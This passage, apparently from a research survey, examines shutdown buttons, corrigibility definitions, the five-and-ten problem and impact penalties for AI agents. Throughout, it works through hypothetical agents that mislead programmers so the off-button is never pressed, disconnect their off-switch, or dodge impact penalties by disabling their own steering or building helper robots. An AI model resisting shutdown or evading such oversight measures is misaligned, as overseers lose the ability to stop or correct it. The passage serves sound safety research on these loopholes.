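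The fallback also has limits, because a sensor can detect a violation of the model only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback preserves safety if it intervenes at the start of the violation, but measurements arrive only at intervals. If a valve has stuck open, a command to close it may do nothing. The 2016 paper therefore assumes a bound on how far the real system deviates from the model, since no guarantee is possible without one. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that the model is exact, but someone still has to justify the bound.

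A bug in the software that runs the monitors could also undo the guarantee. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proofs to the executable controller, so safety depends on whether the physical environment matches the model. Verified monitors check this match as the system runs. The researchers tested the controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

### Errors in the world model

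Proposals for guaranteed safe AI apply similar ideas to much larger models. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to auditing or monitoring at run time. For a self-driving car, they suggest monitors that check whether the assumptions about road conditions still hold and switch to a backup system if those assumptions are about to fail. The backup has a smaller safety specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

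For proofs based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within the domain where the theories are accurate. Staying in the domain then becomes part of the guarantee instead of an assumption, so a system that leaves violates its specification. If the guarantee applied only while the system stayed in the domain, a system that left would satisfy it vacuously. This remedy requires knowing where the domain ends, which is easier for a physical theory than for a model of an economy.

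They recognize that we may not be able to build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour. They suggest that the world model instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof cover all of them. A larger set makes the assumption harder to break, but it also makes safety harder to prove. If the set includes every way a person could step in front of a car, it may be impossible to prove that any moving car is safe.

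A capable planner can also make model errors more frequent through the actions it selects. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), errors can accumulate over an imagined sequence of events, and optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is wrong about one action in a thousand. If a planner compares 10,000 actions, about ten of the predictions will be wrong, and if a few are far too favourable, the planner will probably choose one of those actions. Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ is therefore valid only if ε applies to the steps the chosen policy takes. An error rate measured on typical actions could be much too low.

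*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. An agent would refine both with experience and use them to detect, measure and correct departures from its specification. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error. It presents the combined system as a research vision, so the paper is not yet evidence that the approach works in open-ended settings.

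The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the institutions behind Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, changed its practical plans the most. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned a selection process for a dedicated machine-learning research team because frontier models had improved faster than it expected and it would probably have selected no team.

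The revised plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes an open-source toolkit that could help large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster. One of its guiding questions is how people can formally model more types of systems. If proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk will lie in the models and assumptions behind them, and a faster prover cannot check whether those match the real world.

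## Conditional promises when the agent controls the condition

An agent can keep the promise "if told to stop, I will stop" by making sure that nobody tells it to. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an imagined AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. The AI can escape destruction without defying a command by gaining control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

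A similar problem affects agents that choose by proving statements of the form "if I do this, I get that". Such an agent can prove "if I take ten dollars, I get nothing" and so take five dollars instead. The statement is then true because the agent never takes the ten. In both cases, the agent's own decision causes the antecedent failure.

### Requirements for a stop button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or turn it off. They study an agent with a shutdown button that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They want a utility function with five properties:

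1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. The agent has a reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The first property is the conditional promise to shut down on command. The second stops the agent from keeping that promise vacuously by preventing the command. The Safe Interruptibility gridworld tests for this second property. The fourth rules out an agent that shuts down on command but leaves programs it created to carry on its work. The fifth rules out an agent that always shuts down immediately.

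None of the five requires the agent to fix a button that breaks by itself. An agent could leave everyone free to press the button and obey every signal that arrives, yet be impossible to stop because a wire has corroded. In their informal description of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues do ask that an agent tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise lists wanting to preserve the switch as separate from not wanting to prevent or cause its use.

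An agent can easily be designed to shut down when its button is pressed and still have an incentive to control whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 2 if it shuts down after a press, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected utility is 6. If it can mislead its programmers into never pressing the button, and doing so lowers its utility by 1, it expects 9. It would therefore prevent the press, even though it would still shut down if one occurred. If shutdown were worth 12 instead, the agent would give up some utility to get the button pressed.

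Utility indifference tries to remove both incentives by compensating the agent after a press. For each first action a, it adds this amount to the utility of shutting down:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will sacrifice nothing to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent observes a press, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes no press will come. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery, it will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops on command.

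Conditioning on "no press" also gives the agent an incentive to press its own button after a bad outcome. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation raises its expected utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

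### Orders that never come

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define obedience in a way that still applies when the user never gives an order. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time a user spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when she does.

In their model, H = 0 means that the user orders a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down. A weak form of obedience requires the probability of disobeying an actual order to be zero:

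P(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0

If the user never gives an order, any agent satisfies this. The full definition is instead:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The intervention do(H = 0) replaces whatever normally determines the user's request with an order to stop, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The agent must therefore shut down in this altered model even if no real user would ever give the order. An agent that has disconnected its own off-switch does not meet this requirement.

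Obedience alone doesn't stop the agent from influencing the user, so Carey and Everitt add two requirements. *Vigilance* means the user orders a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would do better on average if the system shut down. The agent must ensure this, so it cannot deceive her into withholding a necessary order. But vigilance is a conditional, and an agent can satisfy it vacuously by becoming so indispensable that shutting down would always be worse. *Caution* closes this loophole by requiring that the expected utility of shutdown never fall below a neutral level of zero.

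In the invented cases below, the user never orders a shutdown.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Weak obedience | Full obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides serious harm, but would stop if told | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Serves the user well, but would ignore an order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Makes the user so dependent that stopping would harm her | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shuts down immediately, which harms nobody | yes | yes | yes | yes |

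An agent that meets all three full requirements is called shutdown instructable, and Carey and Everitt prove that it has non-negative expected utility for the user. Whenever a shutdown would be better for her, vigilance guarantees that she orders one, and obedience guarantees that the agent shuts down. On average, she therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. The last chatbot in the table also qualifies, so the definition does not require an agent to be useful. Soares and colleagues' fifth property is still needed to require usefulness.

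The second chatbot becomes a problem if the user changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of non-obstruction, which requires that the user do at least as well as she would with a shutdown, even if her values and behaviour change, provided the changes don't make her less vigilant. Orders she doesn't give today matter because she may want to give them later.

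Utility indifference guarantees only weak obedience, and only under assumptions that include every instruction having a positive probability under every policy. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, does not need that assumption. Its objective is the sum of the expected task reward given do(H = 1), meaning no shutdown order, and the expected shutdown reward given do(H = 0). The agent plans for both situations as if its actions could not affect which one arises, so it has a reason to keep its machinery able to stop.

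Both results assume that an indifferent agent leaves the user vigilant, but causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep her properly informed. Caution and vigilance are also hard to specify, because both depend on what is actually good for the user. Carey and Everitt point out that programmers who already knew what was good for her could build an agent to pursue it directly, and would have much less need for an off-switch.

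### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's goals so that no gain on its task can outweigh a safety violation. In each round, the agent can disable its off switch and act, wait for approval, or turn itself off. If it waits, a human replies "on" or "off". The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts. The weights in the table are invented, but they satisfy the theorem's conditions if task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is 0.5.

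| Part | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unaffected, down to −1 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 to −1, using a form of attainable utility preservation | 5 |
| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The assistant loses 20 points on deference if it acts without approval, and it can gain at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task). It therefore waits, provided that waiting leaves the switch as it was. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy for a single round waits for approval, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues the task.

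The assistant must defer by waiting in every round, whether or not the human wants to intervene, so it can't satisfy the rule by avoiding a triggering condition. However, the model is based on the assumption that the human can reply. The switch-access score protects that ability only from changes the assistant makes. In a revised version from 2026, Nayebi notes that if the human already cannot reach the switch, the low-impact score adds no penalty, because nothing has changed.

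In that version, the switch-access score compares the chance that the switch works after the assistant's move with the chance if the assistant had done nothing, and penalizes a difference in either direction. An assistant that repaired a broken switch would therefore lose as many points as one that broke a working switch. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' wish for agents that repair safety measures.

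An assistant that sends no messages also gets the full score for truthfulness, because "every message is true" holds when there are none. The human may then lack the information needed to decide whether to reply "off". Nayebi's result that the human benefits on average assumes the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure this.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. If the learned score is off by at most ε₁ and the assistant's policy falls short of the best score by at most ε₂, the probability of a failure in one round is at most C(ε₂ + 4ε₁). C depends on the weights and is 3.2 for those in the table. When ε₂ + 4ε₁ is 0.01, the bound is 3.2%, but when it is above about 0.31, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

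The extension to several rounds covers only agents that give very little weight to the future. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, α₁ to α₅ are the weights in the table's order, and B is the largest possible task score. One margin is always smaller than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make M larger than 4.5α₄. That margin can therefore meet the requirement only if 9γ < 1 − γ, which means that γ is below 0.1.

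The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It is proportional to 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. For γ = 0.05 and five rounds, this factor is about 168,000, so the bound is meaningful only if the error is tiny.

The multi-round guarantee of benefit to the human has an even narrower range. Nayebi describes it as non-vacuous when the worst expected task utility in any round without failures is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the worst expected utility must equal B, and the permitted error is zero. The single-round theorem does not have this problem.

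Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent that an attacker has modified, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but finding no violation in those steps does not rule out a later one.

### The five-and-ten problem

In a shutdown problem, the programmers can at least describe the shutdown order separately from the agent. This is harder for an agent that reasons about its own code, because it might be able to prove in advance what it will choose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent A that can take five or ten dollars and a universe U that pays whatever amount A takes. Both A and U have access to A's source code.

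The agent searches for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

The agent takes five if it finds a proof that taking five pays x and taking ten pays y, with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes five, even though the rule looks sensible because it requires a proof that five pays more.

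The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Write □P for "P has a proof in this system". The theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

If a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if A takes five, U pays 5, and if A takes ten, U pays 0".

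1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes five.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The mutation test from model checking reveals the fault, because the statement still holds when "U pays 0" is replaced with *false*. "If A takes ten, U pays a million" is also true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. More thinking does not help the agent, because the agent makes the statement true by acting on it.

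*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out that the agent in effect follows the rule "if I can prove I will take five, I take five", but a proof that one will do something is not a good reason to do it.

The derivation depends on how the agent searches. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a statement can have a proof without the agent's particular search ever finding it. The objection is correct in general, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies what the argument needs. For an agent that looks for a payoff for each action, it must be provable that the agent would find "ten pays 0" before any other statement about ten. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends doing whatever would have seemed wisest in advance.)

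An agent that tries short proofs first takes the ten dollars in this simple universe, because the honest proofs are very short. But this protection is fragile. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long calculation before the universe pays out the larger amount. The honest proof then has to work through that calculation and may be longer than the spurious proof, which can ignore it.

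Limited computing power does not rule out the problem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources, and uses it to show that programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Taking any action that the agent can rule out

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) presents a repair that Vladimir Nesov suggested. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. This is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

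If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the agent will not take ten. The agent would find such a proof and take ten, making the proved statement false.

This also removes the spurious counterfactual. From the universe's code, the system can prove "if A takes ten, U pays 10". If it could also prove "if A takes ten, U pays 0", it could prove that A does not take ten, which the previous argument rules out. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes ten.

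The rule prevents the agent from proving that the condition "A takes five" is false, even though the agent never takes five. The rule's trigger also never occurs, so a vacuity checker that examined the agent's runs would report the rule as idle, but removing the rule could bring back the five-and-ten problem.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the rule is hard to avoid for one class of agents. These agents consider each action in turn and try payoffs in a known order, keeping the first one they can prove the action yields. If such an agent could prove that it will not take an action, it could prove any payoff for that action, so it would keep the first one on the list. Putting an impossibly high payoff first would then make the agent take the action, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that knows only the available actions and possible payoffs must begin with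 a payoff at least as high as any possible one to guarantee the best result.

The repair has several drawbacks. It deliberately limits what the agent can know about itself, and Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. Slepnev's agent also needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a statement has a proof even when an ordinary search would never end.

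The rule also conflicts with some safety proofs. Suppose engineers want to prove that an agent will never open a furnace door, and opening the door is one of the actions it considers. If they found a proof in the agent's own formal system, the agent could find it too and would open the door, so they will never find one if the system is sound. They would need to remove the action from the agent's options or use a stronger system for the proof.

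### What would happen otherwise

An agent that uses probabilities has the same difficulty in another form. To calculate its expected payoff given that it takes ten, it must divide by the probability that it takes ten. If it is certain that it won't, it is dividing zero by zero, so the expected payoff is undefined.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the answer reasonable. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be insane if it did so. If this is why it goes left, it has judged the right-hand path by the damage that would make it go that way.

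Another approach is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the counterpart of Nesov's rule for agents that use logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

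A random action can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, but would reject an applicant that steals as a matter of policy. An applicant that learned from its random thefts would therefore think deliberate theft much safer than it is.

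Scott Garrabrant had also conjectured that the length of proofs could help to identify genuine consequences. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays 5 for action 2. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. Since mathematicians generally accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 should pay 10. But Peano arithmetic can prove that it pays 0:

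1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then there is a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that proof and conclude that the agent takes action 1. It therefore proves that the universe pays 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Action 1 therefore pays 0.

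This proof is also fairly short, so its length does not mark it as spurious.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, because these logics satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem. It presents two alternative logics that avoid this inconsistency.

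Vacuous obedience and the five-and-ten problem have similar remedies. Assuming that every instruction has a positive probability keeps a shutdown order possible, much as random exploration keeps each action possible. But the cosmic-ray example shows that this isn't enough, because the agent may still expect the wrong consequences. Solving either problem requires an account of what would happen if the condition held, and that account must not depend on why the agent expects the condition to be false.

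For a shutdown order, the intervention do(H = 0) provides a counterfactual if the causal model is correct. Soares and colleagues suggest that the same kind of counterfactual reasoning might also fix the coin example. Their indifferent agent treats "no press" as evidence about the coin, although preventing the press would not change how the coin lands.

For the five-and-ten problem, someone outside can do the same by replacing the agent with a different program. A program that takes ten receives 10. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could search for proofs about such substitute programs and evaluate its choices correctly in this simple universe. However, these theories are meant to explain agents that can, for instance, recognize copies of themselves. If two copies face the same choice, replacing only one ignores that the other will choose the same way. To replace both, the agent must know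 which parts of the universe depend on its decision. Demski and Garrabrant regard how to work that out from the inside as an open problem.

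## Impact penalties and agents that restrict themselves

Designers can rarely list everything that an agent should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase on the shortest path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need one for every other fragile thing in the room. An impact penalty is more general because it lowers the agent's reward whenever the agent changes the world in a way its task doesn't require.

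A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette and so must break some eggs. They instead subtract a penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to stop the agent from walking through the vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that the agent still breaks eggs to make the omelette.

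### Measuring the deviation

One could measure impact by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But after one irreversible act, the agent can't reach the baseline and the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose, avoids this by considering every state. Let R(x; y) be the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and the agent can get to y in exactly three steps, R is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If it can never get there, R is 0. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S:

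d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Every further broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Nayebi's low-impact score is based on its method, attainable utility preservation. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing.

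- PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
- New reward = task reward − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The reasoning is that breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder for a robot to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. The auxiliary goals can therefore be random, and five were enough in one of the paper's grids.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues include gains because avoiding shutdown makes an agent better able to achieve almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support this choice. When they measured change against what would have happened had the agent never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any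 change left it alone.

Both measures depend on what the agent could do next. An agent can therefore alter its measured impact by altering its own abilities.

### What each baseline gets wrong

The *starting-state* baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues, who designed the grid, call this interference.

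The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to save a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as an impact at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break. This behavior is called offsetting.

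The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, and putting it back does not reduce the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of their penalty on small grids. The table gives the results for three of these tests.

| Version of the penalty | Leaves its off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a moving pallet pass |
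|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, any change | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction, any change | yes | no | yes |
| Starting state, any change | no | yes | no |

The stepwise versions in the table also needed an inaction rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing for several more steps after both the action and the baseline, then compares the results. Without one, delayed harm isn't penalized. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it does break, it also breaks in the baseline. In another example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the off-switch is only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it at the next. If disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down, the penalty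 would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor in their experiments.

The stepwise baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it had done nothing, the car would have crashed and the coffee would have spilled anyway.

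It also removes the incentive to prevent harm that the agent's earlier actions would cause. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty.

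### When the agent does nothing

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty, because its action is the same as the baseline. Such an agent therefore satisfies a guarantee that the penalty will stay below some limit.

The weight λ determines whether the agent has any incentive to reach the goal. In most of Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals SCALE, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at their usual setting of λ = 0.67, but when λ is above 1 it is negative, so the agent never reaches the goal.

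The off-switch test has a related weakness. An agent in that grid cannot both leave the switch alone and reach the goal, so the best possible result is to cause no side effect and leave the task undone, which a do-nothing policy also achieves. Only the other grids test whether the penalty allows useful work, because the best result there requires completing the task.

A common way to choose the penalty weight λ is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down may take the agent directly from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement eventually changes almost everything. A high λ discourages all movement there, and with a low λ the penalty may not distinguish a serious side effect from a harmless change in the weather. *Calibrating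 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Its guarantee also relies on the agent always choosing the baseline action once the weight is high enough.

### A red button and a blue button

An agent can also lower its penalty while it keeps working. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows this in a small grid. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button. The penalty has one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button, and for now uses the inaction baseline.

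If the agent is d steps from the red button, its attainable value for that goal is γᵈ. Armstrong does not specify γ, so this example uses γ = 0.9.

- The agent starts eight steps from the red button, where its attainable value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. An agent that did nothing would stay there, so this is also the baseline value.
- A short corridor to the blue button passes one step from the red one. The attainable value there is 0.9, so the penalty for gained power is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47.
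- A winding corridor never comes within eight steps of the red button, so an agent that takes it pays no penalty for gained power. But the trip takes 28 turns, which discounts the reward of 1 to about 0.05.

With a heavy penalty on gains, the agent takes the winding corridor, as its designer would want. But if it can first make itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the short corridor past the red button without being able to press it. Its attainable value is then 0, even when the button is one step away.

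A one-sided penalty, which counts only gains, is max(0 − 0.43, 0) = 0. A two-sided penalty, which counts any change, is |0 − 0.43| = 0.43. In both cases the agent crosses the same squares as an agent that kept its steering and received a penalty of 0.47.

The two-sided penalty is harder to avoid, but the agent can do so by restricting itself more carefully. Suppose it fits its steering with a timed lock. When the agent is one step from the red button, the lock makes it wait seven turns before it can steer, so pressing the button would take eight turns. Its attainable value is then 0.9⁸, which equals the baseline. If the lock adjusts its delay so that the total is always eight turns, the agent can pass the red button without incurring either penalty.

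### Building a helper

In Armstrong's main example, an agent uses parts lying next to it to build a subagent, a second robot that works towards the same reward. Under the stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, the agent can proceed as follows.

1. It assembles the robot without legs. It stays eight steps from the red button, so its attainable value remains 0.43.
2. It programs the robot to wait for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants done.
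3. It attaches the legs. If the agent set off for the red button now, the robot would wait long enough not to get in its way, so the attainable value is still 0.43.
4. From then on, the agent does nothing. Its action and its baseline are identical, so its penalty is zero whatever the robot does.

The stepwise baseline does not penalise the agent for anything that would happen without its latest action. This keeps the agent from interfering with the sushi, but once the robot is active, the agent is not penalised for the robot's behaviour either, just as it is not penalised for the customer's.

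Under the plain inaction baseline, step 4 no longer guarantees a zero penalty, because the baseline is now a world in which the robot never existed. However, the penalty still measures only the builder's own ability to press the red button, not the robot's. The builder waits eight steps from the red button, with an attainable value of 0.43, while the robot takes the short corridor, passes within one step of the red button, and reaches the blue button in nine turns. This plan beats the winding corridor if the builder needs fewer than 19 turns to make the robot.

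The penalty does limit the robot. If the robot obeyed orders, the builder could have the red button pressed in one turn by shouting, and the builder's attainable value would rise to 0.9. If the robot were going to press the red button anyway, the builder could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting, so its attainable value would rise as the robot approached the button. With a helper, the penalty only stops the two machines from pressing the red button, although it was meant to stop the agent from gaining the power to press it.

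A penalty on lost power is more robust. In another version of the grid, the red button is 15 steps away, which gives a baseline value of 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21, and there are no spare legs. If the builder gives the robot its own legs and sets it free, the builder can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable value falls to 0 and the penalty is 0.21. The builder can avoid this penalty by keeping the robot obedient and near enough to press the button on command, but then the builder has not lost the ability to press the button.

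| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Plain inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's power | The helper escapes it | The helper mostly escapes it |
| Losses of the agent's power | The helper escapes it | The limit holds |

The difference in the last column arises because a builder and a robot that cooperate fully can do everything the builder could do alone. The pair's ability therefore stays above any minimum that the penalty maintains for the builder, but it can exceed a maximum set for the builder. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation (limiting power) more than that of relative reachability (keeping states within reach).

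But relative reachability also has a weakness. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that a sufficiently powerful agent can make large changes and still be able to reach as many states as before. They also point out that an agent does not need to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it.

### Closing options

Armstrong's general result is that if a penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. The simplest way is to disable its own steering. Building a helper gives the agent finer control, because the helper's program can specify exactly how much it would assist or obstruct the agent in situations that will never occur. The result applies most clearly to gains in power, because the agent can cancel a gain by closing off options but can't make up for a loss that way.

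In an earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the robot satisfies a two-sided penalty by making a promise it never has to keep. The builder's attainable value depends on how quickly the builder could reach a place where robots gain the power to teleport. The robot goes there and gains that power. It then commits to teleporting the builder to the red button if the builder ever asks, after a delay that keeps the attainable value at its old level, and dismantles the builder. The promise keeps the penalty low even though the builder never asks, which is the same antecedent failure as in the request formula.

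Armstrong designed all these policies by hand. They prove that the loopholes exist but don't show how easily a learning agent would find them. An agent that cannot build machines or alter itself may never have the opportunity to exploit them.

### Replies and counter-replies

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objects that the stepwise baseline was never meant to work without inaction rollouts. A rollout that starts when the helper is finished would include everything the helper does afterwards. The designer could also choose auxiliary goals that any active helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper was created.

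Armstrong replies that this requires a general way to identify a subagent, which may be impossible. The commenter answers that the designer only has to identify the state before the helper exists, which seems right. But Armstrong also argues that the penalty for building the helper must be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. Building a helper with fine control over the auxiliary goals might carry the lowest penalty of any useful option.

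Armstrong also argues that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into a plain inaction baseline that starts when the helper does. The helper then escapes limits on gained power in the way described above. It gets even more freedom if the rollout assumes the builder will follow some policy other than doing nothing. The builder can program the helper to behave well only while the builder follows that policy. In reality the builder does nothing, so the condition fails almost immediately.

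Some impact measures track the state of the world directly, without referring to the agent. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier proposal, known as "twenty billion questions", that tracks a vast number of facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the difference between these values and the ones expected in the baseline. With a plain inaction baseline, building a helper gives the agent no advantage, because the penalty is the same whichever machine changes the air pressure. With a stepwise inaction baseline and no rollouts, the penalty still drops to zero once the agent stops acting.

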